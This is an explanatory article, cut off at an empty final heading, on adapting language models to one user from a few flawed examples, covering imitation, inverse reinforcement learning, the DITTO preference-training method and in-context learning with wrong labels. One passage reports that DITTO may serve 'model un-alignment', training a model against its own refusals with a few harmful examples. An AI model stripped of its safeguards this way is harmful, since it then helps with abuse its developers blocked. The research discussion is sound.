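# Aligning an AI system to one person from a few flawed examples

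## Learning what a person wants from what they do

Few-shot personalization means adapting a language model to one user from roughly one to ten examples of what that user writes or does. Companies train general-purpose models on text and feedback from many people, so the resulting style suits the average person in that group. A particular user may want shorter emails, a warmer greeting or a firmer way of turning down work. Per-user alignment means making a model act on that user's preferences instead of the average.

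The examples are few because users won't supply more. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* that ordinary fine-tuning can need about a thousand samples, which is too much work to ask of one person. Their method uses fewer than ten. The experiments in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) use one, two, four or eight interactions per user. But according to *PRISP* (2026), existing personalization methods get much worse with less than 1% of the usual training data.

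Each example is a demonstration, a piece of behaviour that a system learns from, and the person behind it is the demonstrator. For Shaikh and colleagues, a demonstration can be an edit to a model's draft, a past interaction that the user liked, or a text that the user wrote from scratch. They also assume that demonstrators do the best possible job by their own standards, but people often don't. They mistype, they make the same error every time they estimate how long work takes, and sometimes they intentionally do something that an assistant shouldn't help with.

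In a hypothetical case, a freelance translator gives an assistant five past replies to clients who had asked for a delivery date. The jobs are similar, and each takes the translator four days. Four of the replies promise delivery in two days, and one promises it in four. The assistant must now draft a reply to a sixth client who has asked the same question.

### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

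A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When a client asks for a date, for example, the translator writes "two days" with some probability and "four days" with another. A reward function is a numerical statement of how good each outcome is for the person. It might give ten points for winning a job and subtract three for every day of lateness. A person's behaviour is easier to obtain than a reward function, which nobody writes down for their own life and which is hard to write even for a narrow task. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a programmer would have to specify exactly how to trade one aim off against another.

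One thing to do with behaviour is to copy it. This is imitation, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe it as a supervised learning problem: collect pairs of situations and actions, choose a model, and adjust the model's parameters until its actions match the demonstrator's. A common way to score the match is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the demonstrated actions. For the translator one can do this by hand. If *q* is the probability of promising two days, the model should maximize

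4 log *q* + log(1 − *q*),

and the maximum lies at *q* = 4/5. The copy promises two days in four cases out of five, just as the translator did. (A real language model starts with habits of its own, so five examples would push it towards that figure without necessarily reaching it.)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Once a system has the reward function, it can make its own plans and no longer needs to do what the demonstrator did.

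Inferring the reward is useful mainly because new situations come up. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that must cross a city quickly, given some example routes from an expert. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a certain junction, but has nothing to go on at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that infers the reward can learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply this anywhere in the city. Similarly, if the translator's next client offers extra money for a rush job, none of the five replies covers that, but a reward function that weighs money against lateness still gives an answer.

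*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A policy learned by imitation failed completely. With a reward function inferred by a method designed to find rewards that still apply when conditions change, the robot could learn a new crawling gait. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues inferred how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They used data from 110 million trips, far more evidence than five emails provide. Recommendations based on the inferred preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

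A system that copies a person's actions can also compound its own errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) restates a theorem by Ross and colleagues on how these errors grow. If the system errs at a rate ε in the situations that the demonstrator visited, its expected number of errors over *T* steps can grow in proportion to *T*²ε, because each error leads to less familiar situations, where further errors are more likely. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, *T*²ε is 10, while *T*ε is 0.1. Growth proportional to *T*ε is attainable if the demonstrator also says what to do in the situations the system reaches, but this means asking the person for more work.

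The other reason to infer a reward is that the person may not be very good at the task. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists outperforming humans among the main uses of a learned reward function, along with transfer to new environments and interpretability. In four replies out of five, a perfect copy of the translator would make a promise it can't keep. If the translator wants to keep clients happy, a system that infers this goal can achieve it better than the translator does.

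But imitation has the advantage that the demonstrated actions don't need to be good, since it only has to predict them. IRL needs an assumption about how a person's wants turn into actions, since otherwise the actions are no evidence about the wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link the planner. It is a function *p* that maps a reward function *R* to a policy π, so π = *p*(*R*), and it contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. To infer *R* from behaviour that comes from π, an observer has to assume some *p*. Ng and Russell assume optimal behaviour, which is a generous choice of *p*.

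### A language model as a policy

These ideas come largely from work on robots and games, but they apply fairly directly to text. In Sun and van der Schaar's account, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The color of the sky", the model picks "is", and given that longer text, it picks "blue". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action, as do Shaikh and colleagues. The two descriptions are compatible because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

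Sending an email doesn't produce a score the way winning or losing a game does, so any reward function for text has to come from data about people. Language models are first trained by imitation. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and supervised fine-tuning continues this on a smaller set of good answers. Sun and van der Schaar class both as behaviour cloning.

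There are two basic ways to give a model the translator's five replies. One is to paste them into the prompt, above the new client's message. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the replies have no influence once they are removed. The other is to train the model on them, which changes its parameters to make similar replies more probable. That change persists and can affect conversations that have nothing to do with delivery dates.

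A model can learn different things from the same text depending on whether it is trained on the text or given it in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. In one test, the model was trained on sentences about fictional celebrities that gave the name first and the description second. It then had near-zero accuracy when it had to pick the name that matched a description. With the whole training set in the prompt instead, it got nearly everything right. The advantage of prompting was smaller on other tests, and it almost disappeared on questions about categories for which the model had seen only one fact.

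Shaikh and colleagues got the opposite ordering when the task was to write like a particular author, with plain fine-tuning beating examples in a prompt. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, their own training method had an average win rate 33.4 percentage points above that of prompting with examples and 11 points above that of plain fine-tuning. They point out that a prompt can have trouble overcoming the habits that earlier training gave the model. These results don't have to conflict, since reasoning from a fact and picking up someone's style are different skills. An assistant for the translator needs both, because it should sound like the translator and work out what the translator is trying to do.

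### Four readings of the five replies

Suppose the assistant knows that the jobs take four days. What it should write to the sixth client depends on why the translator kept promising two days. There are at least four possible explanations.

The short dates could be slips, meaning random mistakes. The translator knows that the job takes four days and intends to say so, but types the wrong number in a hurry. In that case, the assistant should write "four days", and the translator would agree on seeing the draft. This explanation requires a very careless translator. If slips affect one reply in ten, a set of five replies will contain four or more slips about once in 2,000 sets. If they affect every second reply, this happens about once in five sets. It's also a bit strange that every slip produced the same number, but a careless enough translator could have written these five replies.

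Or the translator may sincerely believe that the work takes two days. This would be a systematic bias, a mistake that pushes behaviour the same way each time. Psychologists call this well-documented bias the planning fallacy. *Backward planning*, a study of how to make time predictions more realistic, defines it as underestimating how long a task will take despite realizing that similar tasks took longer in the past. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that people underestimate their own completion times but not those of others. Their subjects tended to imagine how the plan would unfold and gave little weight to how long earlier work had taken. So a translator whose jobs have always taken four days could go on honestly promising two, and the one accurate reply might have come when the previous job was fresh in mind.

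The right date is again four days away, but here the assistant can't just put it in the draft, because the translator would think it was an error and change it back. A good assistant would show the translator how long the last few jobs took and suggest the later date.

The short estimate may also not be a mistake. The translator may know that the job takes four days, but would rather win it and deliver late than quote a longer date and lose it. Clients grumble, perhaps get a little money off, and come back. A British Psychological Society digest of research on groups that estimated how long a task would take mentions that people may give optimistic estimates partly to look positive to their teammates, so a short estimate isn't always a sincere forecast. If the translator is quoting a short time to win the job, an assistant that just writes "four days" is correcting an error the translator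 never made, and it may lose the translator the job. It should try to win the work, for example by offering to start today, to send the first half in two days and to take something off the price if the rest is late. None of these offers requires a false date, and the translator wouldn't miss having one.

The least comfortable explanation is that the translator is willing to mislead clients. The translator wants them to believe the two-day date and plan around it, because by the time they find out it is false, it will be too late to hire somebody else. This is a harmful preference, meaning something a person really does want that damages others or the person's own interests. Showing the translator the records would not help, because the translator already knows what they contain. A good assistant could still learn the translator's tone and way of greeting clients from the five replies, but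 it should openly refuse to write the false promise and offer an honest version.

Wanting the job even if it means delivering late is hard to distinguish from being willing to mislead, because either way the translator gives the client a date they don't expect to meet. One test is whether the translator would be content with an honest reply that told the client about the likely delay and had a fair chance of winning the job. A translator who merely puts winning work ahead of punctuality would accept that reply, but one who relies on the client not knowing would not.

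The five replies are the same in all four cases. With slips or a bias, the translator wants to promise dates that hold, but the planner turns this into bad promises. In the other two cases, the planner works fine and the reward function is different. Each combination can produce the same policy, "two days" with probability 4/5 and "four days" with probability 1/5. More replies of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone cannot separate a person's planner from their reward function. An assistant that copies the translator will usually promise the sixth client two days, without having to pick an explanation. An assistant that infers a reward function must pick one. If it assumes that the translator acts optimally, it rules out slips and bias and concludes that the translator cares more about winning jobs than about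 delivering on time.

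## Training on a handful of examples treated as the best possible output

Common training methods treat a person's examples as correct answers and have no step for working out why the person wrote them. Supervised fine-tuning makes the examples more probable. DITTO, the method by Shaikh and colleagues, also makes the model's own alternatives less probable. Under some conditions, this can turn a frequent mistake into a nearly certain one.

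### Making the examples more probable

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request *x* with the text *y* that the user wrote, which consists of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, write the loss for one example as

−Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where π is the model. Training lowers this loss. Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.1 after "I can deliver this in". That token adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22. The loss falls by the same amount whether or not the translator can deliver in two days, since nothing in the formula refers to the delivery.

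*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes two limits of imitation. Imitation can teach what a person can demonstrate, such as format and phrasing, but not what a person can only judge. The model can also at best become as good as the demonstrator. The translator can demonstrate a friendly greeting but can only judge whether a date was realistic, perhaps only after missing it.

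Fine-tuning a model on examples also teaches it the mistakes in them. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 tweets and measured how often the output contained misspellings or nonstandard spellings. The rate was 0.017 in tweets by people, 0.0063 in tweets by a model without fine-tuning, and 0.016 after fine-tuning. This is useful for imitating tweets, but a user may not want their typos in every draft.

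At least the rate didn't go above the human one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* calls fine-tuning "mass-covering", meaning that it trains the model to give some probability to everything in the examples, so the translator's one accurate reply keeps its share. With so few examples, though, a model can also memorize them word for word, so Shaikh and colleagues stop this training early when they use it as the first stage of DITTO.

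### Ranking the user above the model

DITTO stands for Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization. It rests on an assumption about the user. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward that the user gets from text *y* in answer to request *x*, and let π_E be the user's own policy. Shaikh and colleagues assume that

π_E = argmax_π E[*r*(*x*, *y*)],

which means that no policy earns a higher expected reward than the user's. This is the optimal planner from inverse reinforcement learning again. If it holds, text from the model is on average no better than text from the user. So one can ask the model for a reply to the same request, declare the user's reply the winner, and get a comparison without asking the user for anything.

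The assumption is only about averages, so a single draft from the model could still be better than a particular email from the user. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge this but say that treating the user's email as the better one in every pair works well in practice.

The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations. Keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model, π_ref.
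2. For each demonstration, have the current model write ten replies to the same request.
3. Rank the demonstrations above the newest replies, the newest replies above those from the previous round, and so on down to the first round.
4. Draw pairs from this ranking and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked text. After ten training steps, go back to step 2 and write new replies.

In the published experiments, training on pairs stops after 40 steps. Seven demonstrations yield 70 comparisons in the first round alone, which is one reason the method gets more out of them than fine-tuning does.

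In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with one of the newest replies. Another 20% compare a demonstration with a reply from an earlier round, which Shaikh and colleagues call replay. In the remaining 10%, both texts come from the model, and the one from the later round is treated as better. These last pairs also assume that the model improves with each round, which Shaikh and colleagues don't guarantee but found tended to be true.

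To train on the pairs, they use direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from comparisons. For a winner *y*_w and a loser *y*_l, the loss is

−log σ( α log [π(*y*_w|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)] − α log [π(*y*_l|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)] ),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The expression inside σ is the margin. It grows when training raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the loser's.

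In the problem that DPO solves, the model maximizes reward minus a penalty of α log(π/π_ref) for moving away from the reference model. The solution is a π proportional to π_ref · e^(*r*/α). Solving for the reward gives *r* = α log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request. The margin is therefore a difference between two rewards, and the trained model defines a reward function without anyone having to specify it. When α is small, a small difference in reward produces a large change in probability. Shaikh and colleagues use α = 0.05.

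For the translator, if the model drafts a reply that correctly promises four days, the draft still goes into the training data as the worse reply. The more often the model gets the date right on its own, the more correct drafts are labeled as worse.

### Win rates

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on texts by ten students, who wrote emails and essays about controversial topics, and ten journalists, who wrote news articles. They trained a separate model for each author on seven texts. They then showed GPT-4 a text by the author and two generated texts, and asked it to choose which of the two the author had written, based on similarity. The comparison methods included supervised fine-tuning, prompting with and without the seven texts, and SPIN, an earlier method that also ranks demonstrations above the model's own output.

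They also ran a study with 16 people, many of them PhD students with prompting experience. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks, so DITTO had four examples per person. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed nearly half of it. For the other two tasks, they compared pairs of outputs without knowing which method had produced which, giving 320 judgments. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against the others.

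| Method | Student texts | News articles | Email study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO, Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Mistral 7B | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| SPIN, Mistral 7B | 51.6 | 62.1 | – |
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt by the participant | – | – | 46.9 |
| Mistral 7B with examples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 | – |
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
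| Mistral 7B without examples | 27.3 | 18.1 | – |

DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant on the student texts, but its other leads were. It was the best method for only five of the ten students.

The first few examples matter most. Compared with training on one demonstration, the win rate was 5% higher in relative terms with two, 11.9% with three and 15.4% with seven. Regenerating the model's replies each round also matters a lot. When Shaikh and colleagues instead generated all of them at the start, the win rate on student texts fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Removing replay lowered it to 63.6%.

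Cho and colleagues repeated the author test in 2025, with newer models and a stricter choice of authors. Given seven examples in a prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO in 74% of comparisons on student texts and 86.5% on news articles. GPT-4o beat it on news articles but not on student texts. DITTO still ran on Mistral 7B, so these results reflect the underlying models as much as the methods. Cho and colleagues also compared DITTO's output with what the authors had written. The judge was told to pick the text closer to the author's style, and would have chosen DITTO's version 50% of the time if the two were indistinguishable. It chose DITTO's version 25% of the time for students and 10% for journalists.

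### A copied mistake raises the score

All of these author tests reward similarity to the author's real writing. Suppose the translator's real reply to the sixth client mistakenly says "two days", and the judge compares a draft that says "two days" with one that says "four days". The judge will favour the draft that repeats the mistake, or ignore the difference if it looks only at tone, so a model can't lose points for copying the mistake. *HyPerAlign* (2025) reports high win rates against DITTO for a method based on written hypotheses about the author, but it uses the same kind of judge, one that looks for the author's traits and writing style.

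The email study is better in this respect because the participants chose what they liked. A translator who had typed the wrong number would probably notice it in a draft. But a translator who believes two days is correct would prefer the draft that says so, as would one who wants to mislead the client. Many of the study's tasks, such as telling a friend about a recipe, also leave little room for a mistake that matters.

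Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations' quality affects the results, but they didn't vary it. They had a language model rate how similar each person's demonstrations were to each other, and found that DITTO's advantage over prompting was larger when the demonstrations were more alike (a correlation of 0.42). Similarity doesn't protect against systematic bias, because an error that recurs in every example also makes the examples more alike.

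It helps to score quality separately from style. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, generated abstracts of scientific papers in the style of particular authors, using three earlier abstracts by each. They measured style by how often a classifier identified the right author, which was 53.2% of the time for the real abstracts and 31% for abstracts generated without any information about the author, where the classifier had only the topic to go on. Fine-tuning one model across all the authors raised the 31% to 49.8%. But a second judge, which compared the quality of each generated abstract with that of the real one, preferred the generated one 97.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 38.1% after.

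Part of that drop is harmless, because the judge tends to favour text by language models and so gives lower scores to anything that sounds more like a person. But a perfect imitation would get 50%, and the fine-tuned model scored below that, so it lost something besides its artificial style. Fine-tuning would have looked almost completely successful on the similarity score alone.

### A toy case of amplification

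A toy calculation shows how ranking the user above the model can affect a mistake. In it, only two replies are possible, "two days" and "four days". The reply is "two days" in 80% of the demonstrations (odds of 4 to 1) and 10% of the reference model's outputs (odds of 1 to 9).

First, suppose that all the losing replies come from the reference model and that nobody ever redraws them. If the winner and the loser say the same thing, the margin is zero whatever the model does, so these pairs have no effect. "Two days" beats "four days" in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs. "Four days" beats "two days" in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. If *m* is the margin in favour of "two days", the average loss is

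−0.72 log σ(*m*) − 0.02 log σ(−*m*) + constant.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.72 (1 − σ(*m*)) = 0.02 σ(*m*), so σ(*m*)/(1 − σ(*m*)) = 36. Since that ratio equals e^*m*, the best margin is *m* = log 36, or about 3.58.

The translator promises two days only four times as often as four days, but "two days" wins 36 times as often as it loses. The extra factor of nine comes from the reference model, which usually outputs "four days" and so keeps supplying that answer as a loser. A more accurate reference model would make this factor larger.

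The margin is also α times the change in the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) from their value in the reference model. Therefore

new odds = (1/9) × 36^(1/α).

With α = 1, the odds of "two days" are 36/9 = 4, so the trained model says it 80% of the time, as often as the translator does. With α = 0.5, the odds are 36²/9 = 144, and the model says "two days" 99.3% of the time. It almost never gives the accurate reply, which the translator gives one time in five. At DITTO's value of 0.05, the formula gives odds above 10³⁰ to one.

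This can happen even if most of the demonstrations don't contain the mistake. Suppose the translator promises two days in only 20% of replies, and the reference model still does so in 10%. Then "two days" is preferred in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs and rejected in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, a ratio of 2.25. With α = 0.5, the new odds are 2.25²/9, and the trained model makes the mistake 36% of the time. Training exaggerates anything the user does more often than the reference model, including mistakes and the user's favourite greeting, which may be part of why the method is good at style.

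Now suppose that the losing replies always come from the current model, while the reference model stays fixed. Let *s* be the amount by which training has shifted the model's log-odds. The demonstrations started out log 36 ahead of the reference model in log-odds, so they are now log 36 − *s* ahead of the current model. By the same derivation as before, this gap is the best margin. But the margin is also α*s*, so training comes to rest when

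α*s* = log 36 − *s*, which gives *s* = log 36 / (1 + α).

For α = 0.1, the shift is 3.26 and the model outputs "two days" 74% of the time, compared with 77% for α = 0.05. No positive α gives more than 80%, because once the model makes the mistake as often as the translator, "two days" appears as often among the losers as among the winners. The mistake remains, but training no longer amplifies it. Reaching this stable point requires small training steps between redraws. With α = 0.1, fitting the margin completely each time would make the model overshoot in the first round, swing back too far in the next and never settle.

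SPIN updates the reference model as well, which removes the pull back towards the original model. In the toy case, it would settle at exactly 80%. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes SPIN as driving the model's policy towards the demonstrator's. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) notes that SPIN's training signal vanishes once the demonstrations have no advantage over the model's own replies. When Shaikh and colleagues updated the reference model in DITTO, the win rate fell to 45.8%, which they suspect was due to overfitting.

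DITTO falls between the two versions of the toy case. It redraws most of its losers from the current model but reuses some older ones through replay. If two in nine of the losers come from the untouched reference model, which matches DITTO's ratio of replay to new comparisons, the toy case settles at about 94% instead of 77% for α = 0.05. Adding pairs that rank a later model's output above an earlier model's, in DITTO's proportion, raises the rate above 99%.

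Those percentages would poorly predict a real assistant's behavior because the toy case leaves out several things. DITTO's reference model has already had some fine-tuning on the demonstrations, so it would start out making the mistake more often than an untouched model. Training stops after 40 small steps, probably long before the model converges. Real emails also differ in thousands of ways besides the date, and a model has to generalize from the demonstrated requests to new ones.

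It also assumes that the demonstrations disagree. If all five replies had said "two days", that answer would never lose to "four days", and no finite margin would be large enough. The rate would climb towards 100% until training stopped, with or without redrawing. Li and colleagues propose a version of SPIN that sets a finite target for the reward, which would limit the margin but still treat "two days" as the better answer.

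### Training on flawed examples

Li and colleagues note that for many requests, the human answer may be no better than the model's, or partly worse. Comparisons that favor the human answer then mislead the model and can destabilize training. This objection gets stronger as models improve. A person may still be the best judge of their own tone when the model already estimates more accurately how long a translation takes. Cho and colleagues partly address this problem in their method, which puts the model's failed attempts into the prompt with explanations of what was wrong. Before adding an attempt, the model checks whether it is as good as the user's text and, if so, leaves it out. But the user's text is still the standard, so a correct date could count as an error if the user's text gives a different one.

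The most realistic evidence on flawed examples comes from medicine. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters in which a language model drafted part of the clinical note and a clinician edited it. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. These changes may still be correct, because the clinician may know about a recent lab result or a conversation that the model never saw. But a model trained to report lab results that aren't in its input learns to make them up.

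Since the real notes are confidential, Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions and fine-tuned three small models on it. Here too, training on the raw edits made the drafts more like the clinicians' own summaries by several measures, but it also added more unsupported content. They then split each edit into its smallest meaningful changes, classified them and undid the unsupported ones before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content.

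A personal assistant with access to the translator's past jobs could filter in the same way, by noticing that nothing supports the two-day promise. But Jeong and colleagues wanted a model that suits all clinicians, so their filter also removed what they call personal edits, such as one clinician's taste for bullet points. A personal assistant needs those edits, so it would have to separate a user's tastes from their errors, which is harder than telling a supported fact from an unsupported one.

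Robot experiments compare slips and bias more cleanly. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) includes a simulated task in which a robot arm learns to pick up an object by imitating corrupted demonstrations. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded 44% of the time when the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, and 9% when a constant offset was added to them. With evenly distributed errors, the offset cut success from 75% to zero. Random errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when a model fits many movements at once, but a constant offset doesn't. This cancelling probably helps less with emails, because a model that has seen both "two days" and "four days" will write one or the other, not the average.

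Errors can also build up over repeated rounds of training. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports results from several rounds of DPO with deliberately corrupted preference labels. With clean labels, the win rate rose from 58.2% after the first round to 63.9% after the third. At a noise level of 70%, it fell from 49.2% to 42.8%. That much noise is extreme, but the result shows that extra rounds can do harm when the comparisons are wrong. DITTO also trains in rounds, and it never checks whether a demonstration is better than the outputs it is ranked above.

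Other researchers have started to deliberately add flaws to personalization data. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) adds typos, vague references and changes of mind to simulated requests and feedback, so that a system learns to cope with them. It does not address what happens when the texts that the system should imitate are themselves wrong.

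### When the user ranks harm above refusal

Shaikh and colleagues suspect that DITTO will be "especially useful for model un-alignment", meaning removing the restraints that a developer trained into a model. They don't test this, but the algorithm makes it plausible. Suppose a user supplies a few examples of harmful text. The model's own replies to the same requests will at first be refusals or milder versions, and DITTO ranks all of them below the user's examples. Plain fine-tuning would only make the harmful examples more probable, whereas DITTO also trains the model directly against refusing.

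Their results on forgetting show how much a few harmless examples can change a model. After training on one student's texts, the model's success rate on a set of programming problems fell from 31% to 13%. Models trained this way often answered requests for code by writing that they had no idea how to program. The researchers could undo the damage because they had trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, and left the original model intact. When the original model decided for each request whether to use the adapter, the success rate returned to 31%. But this doesn't help against a harmful preference within the person's own field, where the adapter is meant to be used. Separate research has also found that harmful training examples can affect a model's answers to unrelated questions.

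*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), which proposes a more compact way to store what a model has learned about each user, warns that user histories can carry biases or manipulation. It recommends reviewing outputs and giving users transparent controls. Both could help a translator who doesn't realize that the dates are wrong, but a translator who wants clients to believe the false date would approve the draft. DITTO would also have treated an honest offer to deliver the first half in two days as one of the worse outputs during training.

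## Putting wrong examples in the prompt

If the translator skips the training and pastes the five replies into a prompt, the model has to learn what it can from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. They mostly study it with classification tasks, where a prompt might contain sixteen film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by one unlabeled review. Researchers can easily introduce mistakes by changing the labels, then see how the model's answer changes.

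The examples may work in two ways, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the examples only show the model which familiar task to do, and it does the task as it learned to in pre-training. The reviews and the two possible labels are enough for this, even if every label is wrong. In task learning, the model works out from the pairs which output goes with which input, so it learns the mistakes too. With the translator's examples, a model that only recognized the task would write a reply with a delivery date of its own choosing, while one that learned the mapping would promise two days.

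### Random mistakes and consistent ones

The best-known evidence for task recognition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues' *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They tested six language models, each used in two ways, on up to 26 datasets, usually with sixteen examples. Replacing all the labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes lowered scores more. For example, taking the example inputs from unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups they tried.

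But when there are two possible labels, about half of randomly chosen labels will be right by chance. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the classification performance of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, fell by nearly 10%, though it was still better than with no examples.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, made the wrong labels consistent by permuting them. If the possible labels were "plant", "sport" and "animal", every plant in a prompt might be labelled "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant". As the number of examples rose to 40, GPT-J increasingly gave the wrong label that matched the permutation, instead of making scattered errors. At 40 examples, its accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. It was 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct and half were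 permuted.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why consistency matters. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the reverse, and assumes that nine labels in ten fit whichever meaning applies. By Bayes' rule, each correct label multiplies the odds by nine and each flipped label divides them by nine. Eight correct and eight flipped labels therefore leave the odds at 10,000 to 1. But five flipped labels with no correct ones divide the odds by 9⁵ (59,049), making the reversed meaning about six times as likely as the usual one.

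Random labels don't always split evenly. In this calculation, they would make the reversed meaning more likely about 10% of the time with sixteen examples and 21% of the time with forty. This may be part of why random labels did more harm in Halawi and colleagues' experiments. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a similar effect of quantity with worked solutions to reasoning problems. Wrong answers or wrong reasoning in four or five examples made hardly any difference, but on two of the tasks, forty such examples cut accuracy by about half.

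The two accounts are compatible. The model can't learn a rule from random mistakes, so it relies on what it learned in pre-training, but it can learn one from consistent mistakes. Four promises of "two days" look like a rule, whatever the reason for them.

Pan and colleagues found both processes by using arbitrary numbers as labels, so that models couldn't succeed just by recognizing the task. Small models did badly with these labels however many examples they got. Given sixteen examples, two of the largest models (66 and 175 billion parameters) did as well as they did with ordinary labels. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two processes to different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Later work found task learning in much smaller models too. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*,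 Gao (2026) describes how it works with arbitrary labels in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Heads in the middle layers add information about each example's class to the label that follows it, so the model can look up the label for a new input of the same class.

A model can also compute a better answer than it gives. Halawi and colleagues read provisional answers from GPT-J's intermediate layers. With permuted labels, switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. With correct labels, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. They traced part of the problem to heads in the late layers that copy labels from similar earlier examples. Removing five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prompts by 39% on average.

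### When the examples are all there is

A model learns a lot about judging film reviews in pre-training, but nothing about how this translator likes to greet clients. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied tasks more like the greeting, where models could only guess without examples. The models had to infer which arithmetic operation the examples used or what invented words meant. One wrong example among at most eight lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 points in the worst case. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, 81% of its wrong answers followed the rule in the bad example. One wrong example of a personal preference could therefore do more harm than several wrong labels on a familiar task, though these models had at most eight billion parameters and larger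 ones may do better.

Examples that all give the same answer cause a different problem. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models of up to eight billion parameters eight examples labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. No model was right more than 12% of the time. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but never with eight "cat" labels. In another model, the middle layers favoured "dog" nearly every time, but later layers overrode them, much as in GPT-J. In Liu's account, the model treats the labels in the prompt as the full list of possible answers. If something similar happens with dates, the translator's one accurate reply matters a lot because it adds "four days" to the list.

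A second model can correct the examples before the main model sees them. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* by randomly corrupting labels in a task where the model had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. With ten examples in the prompt and half of all labels wrong, one small model's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 51.5%. Correcting the labels with a second model raised it to 76.2%, but they had trained that model on about 370 correctly labelled examples. A user with five emails has far fewer examples, and if the emails all contain the same error, none of them shows the correct version.

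### Correct examples that mislead

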